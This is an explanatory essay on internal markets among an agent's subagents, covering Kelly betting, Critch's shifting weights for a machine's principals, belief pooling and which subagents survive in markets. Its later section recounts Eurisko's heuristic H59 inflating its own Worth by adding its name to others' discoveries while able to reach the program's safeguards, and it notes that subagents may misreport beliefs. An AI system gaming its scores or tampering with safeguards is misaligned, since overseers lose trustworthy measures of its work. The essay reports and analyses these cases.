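Kelly prices also require that traders don't try to influence them. Suppose High and Low share a single fund, both want to maximise the expected logarithm of its final value, and the agent invests according to the average of their reported beliefs. Each has an incentive to exaggerate to pull the average toward its own view. Chambers and colleagues show that High will report 1 and Low will report 0, so the average will be 0.5. With more subagents and outcomes, the average still equals the price in Eisenberg and Gale's market.

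Bettors in Eisenberg and Gale's market can also sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, give an example with three bettors who have equal budgets and beliefs of 0.4, 0.67 and 0.8. The middle bettor sets the price at its own belief and expects no profit, but by reporting 0.6 it lowers the price and expects to gain. In simulations with real forecasts, such opportunities were rare and mostly vanished as the number of bettors grew. A designer who writes every subagent can make them bet their beliefs, but subagents that learn to maximise profit may misreport them.

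### Which equalities are theorems?

| Claim | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth follows Bayes' rule | Theorem | Logarithmic utility, fair odds on every outcome, traders who ignore their effect on prices |
| The market loses at most ln(1/w) more than any trader | Theorem | The same, with no money entering or leaving |
| Kelly betting is a Nash bargain among possible selves | Theorem | Probabilities as weights, utility proportional to money, a fallback of no money |
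| Market equilibrium is a Nash bargain among buyers | Theorem | Fixed budgets, divisible goods, utilities that double with quantities, a fallback of nothing |
| Revaluing open bets is Bayesian updating | Resemblance | Exact only with bets on the intermediate events as well |
| Possible selves own shares of the agent's money | Moral premise | None that mathematics could supply |

Most internal markets fall outside the first two rows. Logical inductors do because their traders have fixed weights, and the Hayek machine does because reward brings in new money. A Hayek program with two thirds of the wealth has been profitable, but that doesn't mean it has a two-thirds probability of being right.

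## What happens to the weights when the parties disagree about facts as well as goals?

The Kelly bettors High and Low disagreed about a coin, but both wanted more money. Parties who share a machine may disagree about the facts and also want different things from it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask how such a machine should act. Its principals, the parties it acts for, might be two companies, two countries or a couple with a household robot. Both must agree on the machine's complete policy before it starts.

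Critch and Russell assume that the principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other, when each judges by its own beliefs and utility. If the principals share beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave both worse off.

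### Sharing a cake of unknown colour

Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

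A robot with fixed weights can't match it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the colour, the robot gives the cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could break the tie by looking at the colour. Even then, one of the two never gets more than half the cake, and so expects at most 20.

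### How the weights move

The general rule takes two steps to derive. First, suppose the machine can choose at random between policies before it starts. Any mixture of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is then achievable too, so the achievable pairs form a region with no dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this region, where it maximises

w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility)

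for some pair of weights. Alice's beliefs determine the first expectation and Bob's determine the second.

Next, Alice's expected utility is a sum over everything the machine might observe. Each term is the probability she gives to an observation, times the utility she expects after it. The policy can name a separate action for every history of observations, so the machine can maximise the total one history at a time. After observing o, it chooses the action that maximises

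w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂

Here P₁(o) is the probability Alice originally assigned to everything observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the utility she would expect from the action under her updated beliefs. P₂(o) and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob. In effect, the machine multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal originally assigned to what happened.

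Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Multiplying each weight by the probability that person gave to red gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A whole cake for Alice now scores 27, a split scores 20 and a whole cake for Bob scores 3. If each had been only 60% sure of their colour, the new weights would have been 0.6 and 0.4. Alice's whole cake would then have scored 18, so the robot would have split the cake.

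Critch's proof uses an imaginary coin. If it lands one way, Alice's picture of the world is correct and the machine should maximise her utility, and if it lands the other way, the same holds for Bob. The machine never sees the coin. The weights are its probabilities for how the coin landed, and it updates them by Bayes' rule. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction that ties facts to values. He speculates that a person who roughly follows such a mixture of outlooks may experience a shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

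Learning affects whose goals count only when the principals differ in both goals and beliefs. If they share beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal, so the ratio of the weights stays fixed and Harsanyi's result holds. If they share a goal but not beliefs, the machine is an ordinary Bayesian agent with two hypotheses.

### The same arithmetic as a bettor's wealth

The rule matches the wealth update for Kelly bettors term by term:

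| | Kelly bettors | Principals of one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | Share of the money | Weight, fixed by bargaining |
| Multiplied by | Bettor's probability for the outcome | Principal's probability for the observation |
| Divided by | Market's probability | Weighted average of the principals' probabilities |
| What the result controls | Size of the next bets | Influence on the next action |
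| Conditions | Logarithmic utility, fair odds | Pareto-optimal policy, any utilities |

If High and Low were principals with equal weights, one toss of heads would change High's weight to two thirds and Low's to one third, just as it changed their wealth. But they would need no money and would never trade, because the policy they accepted at the start settles all their bets.

Weight also differs from wealth in that a party's share of the goods need not match its weight. Alice got the whole cake with a weight of 0.9. If she and Bob had valued cake by the logarithm of its size, and the robot could cut it anywhere, she would have received 90% of it, the share that a Kelly bettor would own.

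The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto-optimal, with weights of 1 and 0. Critch adds that during bargaining, each principal will compare the deal with what it could get alone, and may exaggerate that alternative or misreport its beliefs.

### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a machine of this kind for FrozenLake, a grid on which a simulated robot may slip onto a square it did not aim for. Principal 1 wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes moves fail 20% of the time. The team computed the policy in advance using point-based value iteration, which finds good actions for a sample of possible belief states, here 331.

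In a world without slips, the robot first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied Principal 2's weight, relative to Principal 1's, by 0.8. After eight successes, this relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or 17% of its starting value, and at the ninth frame the robot turned toward goal 1. In a world with slips, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given failure a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the robot went to goal 2.

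Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would rate its chances, since a principal that expects to gain nothing more may try to withdraw. From each point on the robot's path, they ran 100 simulations of the world that the loser believed in. Principal 2 expected a good chance of success until the robot turned away from goal 2, while Principal 1's expectations fell sharply after the first slip.

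These runs illustrate the theorem but don't show that people would accept such a machine. In the reviews published with the paper (NIPS 2018), one reviewer doubted that they would, because people often prefer a fair policy to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The reviewer also thought principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the machine plans from models it already has instead of learning from rewards.

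### Losing influence through an honest mistake

Principal 1's weight could never recover from the slip, because zero multiplied by any later probability is still zero. If Principal 1 had assigned slipping a 1% chance, one slip would have cut its relative weight by a factor of 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

Small errors also add up. Suppose Alice thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, Bob thinks 50%, and Bob is right. One head and one tail together multiply Alice's weight relative to Bob's by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96. After 100 heads and 100 tails, her share of the total weight has dropped from 50% to less than 2%. She loses this weight because of her forecasts, even if the coin has nothing to do with her goals. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the principals are still willing to uphold it after the machine has settled their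 bets.

They also assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. Mongin (2015) shows why this matters with an example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even.

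If the two parties had heard each other's answers, they would have changed their minds. A machine that took their stated beliefs at face value would not account for this. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior probabilities must agree once each one's current probabilities are common knowledge. Critch's rule is therefore for principals whose disagreement comes from different priors, not from private information that they could still exchange.

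### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from the cake policy add up to 54, but the policy always delivers a total of 30, less than the 40 they would get by splitting the cake. They agree on the policy only because Alice expects a red cake and Bob expects a green one.

Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of goods and people to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others value their traditions and think the country is too small to attract much business, so they expect the bridge to add some convenience and leave those traditions alone. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees, but Mongin argues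 that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build.

In his argument, an outside observer has to judge on behalf of the group and needs reasons for the judgment. A preference alone is not a reason. The only reasons available are the individuals' own, and here they conflict, so the observer could accept the shared preference only by ignoring why people hold it.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn the objection into a test. A deal passes if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs and would also prefer it under some single shared belief. Suppose an inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. An investor who thinks the chance is 30% would still put up $1 million for half of the profit. This deal passes because both would want it if they agreed that the chance was 90%, so it shares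 a risk and does not depend on their disagreement.

The cake policy fails if Alice and Bob assign the same probability p to the cake being red. Alice prefers the policy to splitting only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above 2/3, but Bob prefers it only if p is below 1/3.

### Pooling beliefs and goals separately

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proposes a group agent with one set of beliefs and one set of values. He takes a linear average of the members' utilities and a geometric average of their beliefs. For two equally weighted members, the geometric average means multiplying their probabilities for each possible state of the world, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

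In his example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Both value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0, but Gentleman 1 values losing at −5, while Gentleman 2 values it at 0.

| State | Who would win | Gentleman 1's probability | Gentleman 2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 is stronger | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Gentleman 2 is stronger | 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gentleman 2 has a better weapon | 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

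Each is confident of winning, so both want to fight. Then they learn that Gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon. The expected value of the duel changes as follows:

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group that averages beliefs afresh each time | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group that averages beliefs once, then uses Bayes' rule | −0.75 | 0.08 |
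| Group that pools beliefs geometrically | −0.74 | 0.01 |

All three groups at first refuse a duel that both members want, because the average value of a win for Gentleman 2 is −2. The group that averages its members' beliefs again after news arrives is also inconsistent. Its original beliefs imply that it should fight if the weapon turns out to be ordinary, but it refuses when it learns that the weapon is ordinary. Geometric pooling avoids such reversals, because pooling and then updating gives the same beliefs as updating and then pooling.

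Dietrich proves that, unless there are exactly two possible states, only this combination of linear values and geometric beliefs lets a group that maximises expected utility meet three conditions. The group must update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same fact, it must respect unanimous judgements when all members have identical beliefs, and its preferences must change only slightly when its members' preferences change slightly.

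If Alice and Bob's robot followed this method with equal weights, it would split the cake whatever its colour. A principal would keep the same say over goals no matter how badly it predicted. However, any member can veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero, since the product is then also zero. On the frozen lake, Principal 1's certainty would set the pooled probability of a slip to zero, so the first slip would leave the robot with no belief to update. Dietrich excludes such cases by assuming there is always at least one state that every member considers possible.

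The group that averages beliefs only once is also consistent. Before the news, Gentleman 1 gave a probability of 0.9 to there being no better weapon, and Gentleman 2 gave 0.3. After the news, Bayes' rule raises the weight on Gentleman 1's beliefs from 50% to 75%, while the weights on their goals stay equal. Dietrich's conditions exclude this method because the group's beliefs depend partly on its past, not only on its members' current beliefs. The advantage for a designer is that members who forecast accurately gain influence over the group's beliefs without gaining influence over its goals.

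### The case for shifting weights

A defender of Critch's rule can answer that Alice and Bob are making a contract, not asking an observer for approval. Mongin himself separates the claim that a shared preference binds an observer from the principle that people may decide for themselves, and he doubts that spurious unanimity overturns the second. Refusing the bet may also achieve little. If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob can agree beforehand that whoever is wrong about the colour will hand over their half, or they can each buy their own robot. Critch mainly worries that countries unable to agree on a shared system will race to build competing ones, so he wants sharing to look attractive to both sides.

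It is also hard to draw a consistent line between good trades and bad bets. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator that meets three conditions. It allows every trade between people with identical beliefs, it allows unrelated trades of this kind to take place together, and if it allows a pair of unrelated trades, it allows each one alone. Such a regulator must allow every trade. A critic could reject the last condition, because a trade that offsets a risk within a pair may be a gamble by itself.

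The shifting rule doesn't make the robot inconsistent either. The robot follows the best plan for the problem with the imaginary coin, so it never has a reason to abandon it halfway. Dietrich notes that a group can respect every unanimous preference if its values are allowed to depend on the state of the world. The robot's values do, since it gives more weight to Alice's share when the cake is red.

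The reply from consent is weaker when the principals are parts of one agent, because subagents sign no contract. The designer is in the position of Mongin's observer, and the cake policy yields a total of 30 where splitting would yield 40, whatever the designer believes about the colour. This difficulty disappears if all the subagents pursue the same reward, because shifting the weights is then just Bayesian learning. If they represent different goals, the designer has to decide whether to give a goal more control because its subagent predicts well.

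## Which subagents end up with the wealth?

If accurate forecasts bring wealth and wealth brings control, the best forecaster in an internal market should end up controlling it. Economists call the same idea about financial markets the market selection hypothesis. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces it to arguments from the 1950s and 1960s. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast share prices better than average would grow rich and pull prices toward the true value. Later theorems confirm the hypothesis for some markets, but under conditions that many internal markets don't meet.

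### How fast wealth moves

Relative entropy measures how far a belief lies from the truth. If a coin's true chance of heads is q and a trader believes it is p, the relative entropy is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the trader rules out something that can happen.

When two Kelly bettors face the same prices, the prices cancel out of the ratio of their wealth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* shows that the logarithm of this ratio grows each round, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies.

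Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6. A trader called Exact believes it is 0.6, and another called Fifty believes it is 0.5. Exact's relative entropy is zero and Fifty's is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.02. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so if they start with equal wealth, Exact needs about 230 rounds to become a hundred times as rich as Fifty.

That figure is an average. Each head multiplies Exact's wealth relative to Fifty's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. After 230 tosses, Exact is still poorer than Fifty about 6% of the time. Exact also gains much more slowly on a trader with a smaller error, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error. Against a trader who puts the chance of heads at 0.59, Exact would need about 22,000 tosses to build the same average lead.

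A larger difference in information concentrates wealth quickly. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds. The first saw a hidden bit correctly, and the second and third saw the same bit through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. In theory, the first agent should gain about 0.325 per round on the second, 16 times Exact's advantage over Fifty. The first agent ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. In another test, two agents with identical information finished with unequal wealth, so they must have bet differently on the same evidence.

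### What counts as accurate

A forecaster can be more accurate than the market by one measure and still lose money. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

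The forecast has a smaller squared error than the price, but a Kelly bettor who used the forecast would lose 28% of its money on average. It would lose money because the forecast has a higher relative entropy (2.09) than the price (1.46). The forecast's relative entropy is higher because it assigns a probability of only 4% to the outcome that usually happens.

A subagent's wealth also depends on how much it bets. In another of their examples, the true chance is 0.6, the price is 0.5 and the forecaster believes 0.9. The forecast is less accurate than the price, yet a forecaster who always buys one share gains 0.10 per bet on average. A Kelly bettor with the same belief would stake 80% of its wealth each time and soon lose almost all of it.

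### The survival theorem

Exact and Fifty reinvest everything they win. Economists usually study traders who also consume part of their wealth and plan this consumption to maximise expected utility over an unlimited future. A trader's discount factor is the weight it gives to utility one period from now compared with utility today, so a factor closer to 1 means more patience.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved the original survival result for a model of a stock market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing resources. For repeated, independent events like coin tosses, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in one number:

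survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning its consumption falls to zero in the long run. So among equally patient traders, only the most accurate can survive. The theorem requires complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. Total resources must also stay within fixed limits, and the value each trader places on a little extra consumption must grow without limit as its consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

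This happens because Fifty is certain that half of all tosses will be heads in the long run, so it trades away its claims on a future with 60% heads for larger claims on a future with 50% heads. Exact takes the other side, and 60% of the tosses turn out to be heads.

### How patience can beat accuracy

If utility is logarithmic, a trader consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth in each round, equal to 1 minus its discount factor, and bets the rest according to its beliefs. Suppose Exact consumes 4% of its wealth and Fifty consumes 1%:

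| | Discount factor | Its logarithm | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| Fifty | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |

Fifty's wealth now grows about 1.1% per round relative to Exact's, so Fifty is a hundred times as rich after about 430 rounds. The price of heads settles at 0.50, even though Exact knew the right probability from the start. The limit on how far a market of Kelly bettors can fall behind its best member does not apply here, because it assumes that no money leaves the market.

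A less accurate subagent can end up with the wealth if it is slightly more patient. Fifty's error shrinks its wealth relative to Exact's by 2% per round, so Fifty wins whenever Exact's discount factor is more than 2% below Fifty's.

### When errors cancel out

The market can also lose accuracy by selecting the best of several flawed forecasters. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6, but no trader knows this. Fifty believes it is 0.5, and an equally patient trader, Seventy, believes it is 0.7. If they are equally rich, the price is exactly 0.60. Fifty is slightly more accurate by relative entropy (0.020 against 0.023), so it eventually ends up with nearly all the wealth and the price moves to 0.50. For tens of thousands of rounds before that, luck affects their wealth more than this difference in accuracy does, and the price swings between the two beliefs.

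*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this problem and shows that, under certain conditions, it disappears if some traders let their beliefs depend partly on the market's consensus. Fractional Kelly betting has a similar effect. Suppose Fifty and Seventy each stake half the Kelly amount. When Seventy owns nearly everything, the price is near 0.7 and Fifty bets as if it believed 0.6, the correct probability, so it recovers. The same happens to Seventy when Fifty is rich, so neither loses all its wealth.

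### When the traders learn

Traders that revise their beliefs face a stricter test. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* proves that a trader survives only if its total log loss stays within some fixed amount of every rival's. Suppose a learner's total loss exceeds a rival's by ln T after T rounds. After 1,000 rounds, its average loss per round is less than 0.007 above the rival's, which most computer scientists would call successful learning, but its wealth relative to the rival's has fallen to a thousandth of what it was.

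A Bayesian passes this test if the true chance is on its list of hypotheses. If the list contains only near misses, the Bayesian settles on the nearest one, and its share of the wealth shrinks toward zero against any rival that learns the true chance. This can take many rounds. In one simulation, the true chance was 0.7 and the nearest hypothesis on the Bayesian's list was 0.8. A slower learner with 0.7 on its list took almost all the wealth over a million rounds, but during the first 10,000 the Bayesian held half the wealth about half of the time.

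Past success also slows adaptation. Suppose Exact and Fifty again reinvest everything, and after 2,300 rounds the coin's chance of heads changes from 0.6 to 0.5. Fifty is now right, but on average it needs almost 2,300 more rounds to match Exact's wealth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* proposes adding 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis after the update in round t. This lets rejected hypotheses recover sooner, and the total loss it causes if nothing changes is bounded. The equivalent in an internal market would be a small transfer from rich subagents to poor ones that shrinks over time.

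### Missing bets and extra risk

An accurate trader can end up with almost none of the wealth when some bets are unavailable. Suppose the only investment is a risky asset and one trader overestimates what it will pay. This optimist buys heavily and pushes up the price. The accurate trader sees that the asset is now a poor investment, so it sensibly consumes more today and saves less. The optimist's excessive saving can then leave the optimist with nearly all the wealth. In a complete market, the accurate trader could have sold the optimist claims on the good outcomes that the optimist overrated.

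Auctions for control are incomplete in this sense. A subagent on the robot's grid can buy the right to act, but it cannot bet that another subagent's plan will fail. The survival theorem therefore doesn't apply to these auctions, even if every subagent is equally patient.

Overconfident traders can also gain by taking risks that accurate but cautious traders avoid. Suppose an outside bookmaker offers even odds on the coin with a 60% chance of heads. A cautious trader who knows the chance stakes 5% of its wealth each time, and an equally cautious trader who believes the chance is 70% stakes 10%. Wealth grows fastest at the Kelly stake, which is 20% here, so the second trader's error brings it closer to the best stake. Its wealth grows by about 1.5% per round, compared with 0.9% for the first trader.

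J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market for this kind of reason. Blume and Easley object in their survey that the argument takes prices as given. If overconfident and accurate traders traded with each other, prices would reflect the overconfident group's beliefs more as that group grew, and the accurate traders might profit from the mistake.

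*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models careful and careless traders, where each group's success depends on how common the other is. If careless traders create mispricing that careful ones exploit, and careful traders supply liquidity that careless ones need, the two groups can coexist. In Zhang's example, careful traders settle at 37.5% of the market. If each group instead harms the other, 37.5% becomes a tipping point, above which careful traders take over and below which careless ones do. Zhang assumes these benefits and harms rather than deriving them from trades, so the model shows what they would lead to but not how common they are.

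### Separating risk from timing

The usual theory uses one number for both a trader's dislike of risk and its dislike of consumption that changes over time, so a trader who dislikes risk is also reluctant to postpone consumption, even for a high return. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) lets the two attitudes vary separately and proves that less accurate traders can then survive or even dominate, although traders can bet on everything.

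Three effects determine whether an optimist gains or loses wealth relative to an accurate trader. The optimist holds more of the risky asset, so it earns more of the premium that investors receive for bearing risk. Its wealth also swings more, which slows long-run growth. And because it expects a high return, it saves more if it is willing to postpone consumption. Under the usual theory, the optimist always loses overall. If attitudes toward risk and toward postponing consumption are treated separately, the premium and the extra saving can outweigh the slower growth caused by the swings.

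QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture with code, works through an example. Total output fluctuates by about 2% per period, and the optimist overestimates its growth by half a percentage point. Both traders are fairly willing to postpone consumption. The outcome depends on how much they dislike risk:

| Risk aversion | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either one, depending on early luck |
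| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist |

Given the traders' willingness to postpone consumption, the usual theory allows only a risk aversion of 0.67, at which the accurate trader wins.

Even under the usual theory, risk attitudes matter if total resources keep growing. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Hongjun Yan in which the survival index then depends on risk aversion as well. This would apply to an internal market that receives a growing stream of reward.

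All these models also assume that beliefs about an event don't affect whether it happens. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Doyne Farmer studied an economy in which the chance of an event depends on how likely people think it is, as with business confidence. According to *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), the traders never stop disagreeing, and the average belief seems to settle but occasionally reverses without warning. An agent that acts on its own market's prices may create similar feedback between beliefs and events, since its forecasts influence what it does next.

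### When the traders are values

Suppose two subagents share a household robot. Company wants the robot to spend time with the residents, and Stamps wants it to build a stamp collection. They forecast equally well and start with equal wealth. Each round, Company spends 4% of its wealth on its goal and Stamps spends 1%. After about 45 rounds, Stamps is rich enough to spend more on stamps than Company spends on the residents. After 150 rounds, Stamps is a hundred times as rich as Company. The survival index does not depend on whether time with people is worth more than stamps.

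Part of this follows from theorems and doesn't require a market. Blume and Easley's result covers every Pareto-optimal division of resources, including one made by a single planner. If a machine has several principals who discount the future at different rates, Critch's rule must be changed to also multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor in every period. When the principals forecast equally well and share a limited, divisible resource, the most patient one ends up with nearly all of it.

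Applying this to the values of a person or a trained AI system is an extrapolation. It assumes that each value has its own beliefs and discount factor, plans over an unlimited future, and can save its influence. The robot's time today can't be stored, so Stamps can save only by trading an hour now for a claim on a later hour, and something has to enforce that claim. The theorem doesn't apply to subagents that only forecast, such as the traders in a logical inductor, because they have no goals to spend money on.

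Where the extrapolation holds, a subagent that wants only more influence would reinvest all its wealth and overtake any equally accurate subagent that spent some of its own on a goal.

Company hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since it preferred more time with the residents early on and got it. But the designer or the residents may care more about the later years than Company does. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that, in markets among people, restrictions such as borrowing limits can be better than unlimited betting when beliefs differ. A designer could similarly cap what a subagent may stake, or give each value a regular income, as Lai did for users sharing a processor. Company would then never lose all its influence, but the income would support bad forecasters as well as good ones.

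## How do subagents get rich without helping, and what stops them?

Accuracy, patience and luck all move wealth between subagents, but gaps in the rules can also make a subagent rich while it contributes nothing. An early example comes from Eurisko, a program that had no internal money. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program designed fleets for a naval war game, worked on three-dimensional circuits and invented new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own work. Each heuristic had a score called Worth, and heuristics could create, judge and rewrite one another.

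### Claiming credit in Eurisko

One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth, 999. Lenat's team couldn't see why until they monitored it closely. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat finally put a small part of the code out of the heuristics' reach.

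Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, call this kind of heuristic a parasite, since it uses resources and returns nothing of value. Eurisko gave more processing time to heuristics that other heuristics scored highly. Banning heuristics from rewarding themselves would not have been enough, because two heuristics could reward each other. A heuristic could also pass resources to a judge that always scored it highly. This "kickback" would give the judge's scores more weight without changing them. Lenat's remedy works fully only if heuristics can't modify anything that assigns scores, but then the program can't improve its own standards.

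Miller and Drexler proposed replacing the scores with money that came from outside users and that no heuristic could create. A ring of heuristics that only paid one another would then go broke paying for its processing time, just as rent bankrupts a ring of useless objects.

Conserving money would not have been enough to stop H59. In the proposed market, the creators of a heuristic earn royalties from it. If H59 could still add its name to the list of creators, it would take part of the royalties that others had earned. Preventing this requires a second rule, that no heuristic can alter what belongs to another. Without that rule, agents can steal money even when the total is conserved, as Kwee and colleagues noted of Schmidhuber's third PSALM.

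Even with both rules, subagents can get rich without helping if the outside payer's criteria are faulty. Miller and Drexler note that the market selects heuristics for meeting those criteria, so the whole economy will adapt to the fault.

### A free rider at the charger

On the robot's grid, Right pays 8 for the square beside the charger and collects a reward of 10. Suppose another subagent, Horn, responds to the same square by sounding the robot's horn, which wastes power and cuts the reward to 8. What Horn earns depends on who receives the reward:

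| Rule | Reward from outside | Right receives | Horn receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every active subagent receives the full reward | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Active subagents share the reward | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the owner acts and collects | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the system pays out 16 units after receiving 8. Any number of idle subagents could join in without reducing anyone else's payment.

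The second rule conserves money and resembles the usual practice in Holland's classifier systems. If Horn bids 1 for its turn, it makes a profit of 3. Right still pays 8 but receives only 4, so it loses money every time. Once Right goes bankrupt, the robot stops reaching the charger, and Horn earns nothing either. Total reward falls from 10 to 8 and then to zero.

Under the third rule, Horn must buy the square before it can sound the horn. Right bids 8, so Horn has to pay more than 8. Afterwards the charger will yield only 8, so no buyer can pay more than that without a loss. Horn therefore loses money on the resale and has no other income.

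### Selling bad goods to careless buyers

Single ownership doesn't protect a buyer that misjudges what it is buying. Miller and Drexler doubt that any general rule could prevent fraud, because the system would have to understand every promise one program makes to another. They rely on wary buyers instead, and use a simulation of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to illustrate why.

Two players play a game of 200 moves. On each move, both earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns nothing. "Suckers" always cooperate, "con men" always defect, and "tit for tat" players cooperate at first and then copy their opponent's last move. A con man earns 1,000 points from a sucker but only 204 from a tit-for-tat player, while two tit-for-tat players earn 600 each.

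Each strategy's points determined how common it was in the next generation. The con men became dominant for a while, but they lost their source of points as the suckers disappeared, and tit for tat drove them to extinction. Miller and Drexler expect fraud in a new market to follow the same course.

The comparison is loose because a tit-for-tat player remembers how its partner behaved, whereas a Hayek program keeps no record of sellers. It can protect itself only by judging the position for sale, and programs that cheat buyers can continue to do so if new careless buyers keep arriving.

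### Breaking the rules on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic tested their principles by removing them from the Hayek machine. In one set of runs, they chose the winner of each auction at random, with odds proportional to the bids, as Wilson had done in ZCS. In these runs, the machine never solved Blocks World problems with more than six blocks, even with the hand-coded count of correct blocks, and made no progress on Rubik's Cube.

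This change breaks property rights because bidding the most no longer guarantees that an owner keeps the world. It also rewards low bids. Suppose control is worth 10, and two programs bid 9 and 1. The first wins 90% of the time and gains 1, while the second wins 10% of the time and gains 9. Both average 0.9 per auction. With many competitors, the most profitable bid is about half of what control is worth. If every buyer bid that way, a final reward of 100 would lead to a price of 50 one step earlier but only about 0.10 ten steps earlier, so early steps would get almost no credit.

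The runs don't isolate the effect of property rights, though, because random selection also lets worse actions win. If the best bidder won 90% of the time, the agent would make ten correct choices in a row in only about 35% of attempts, even with perfect bids.

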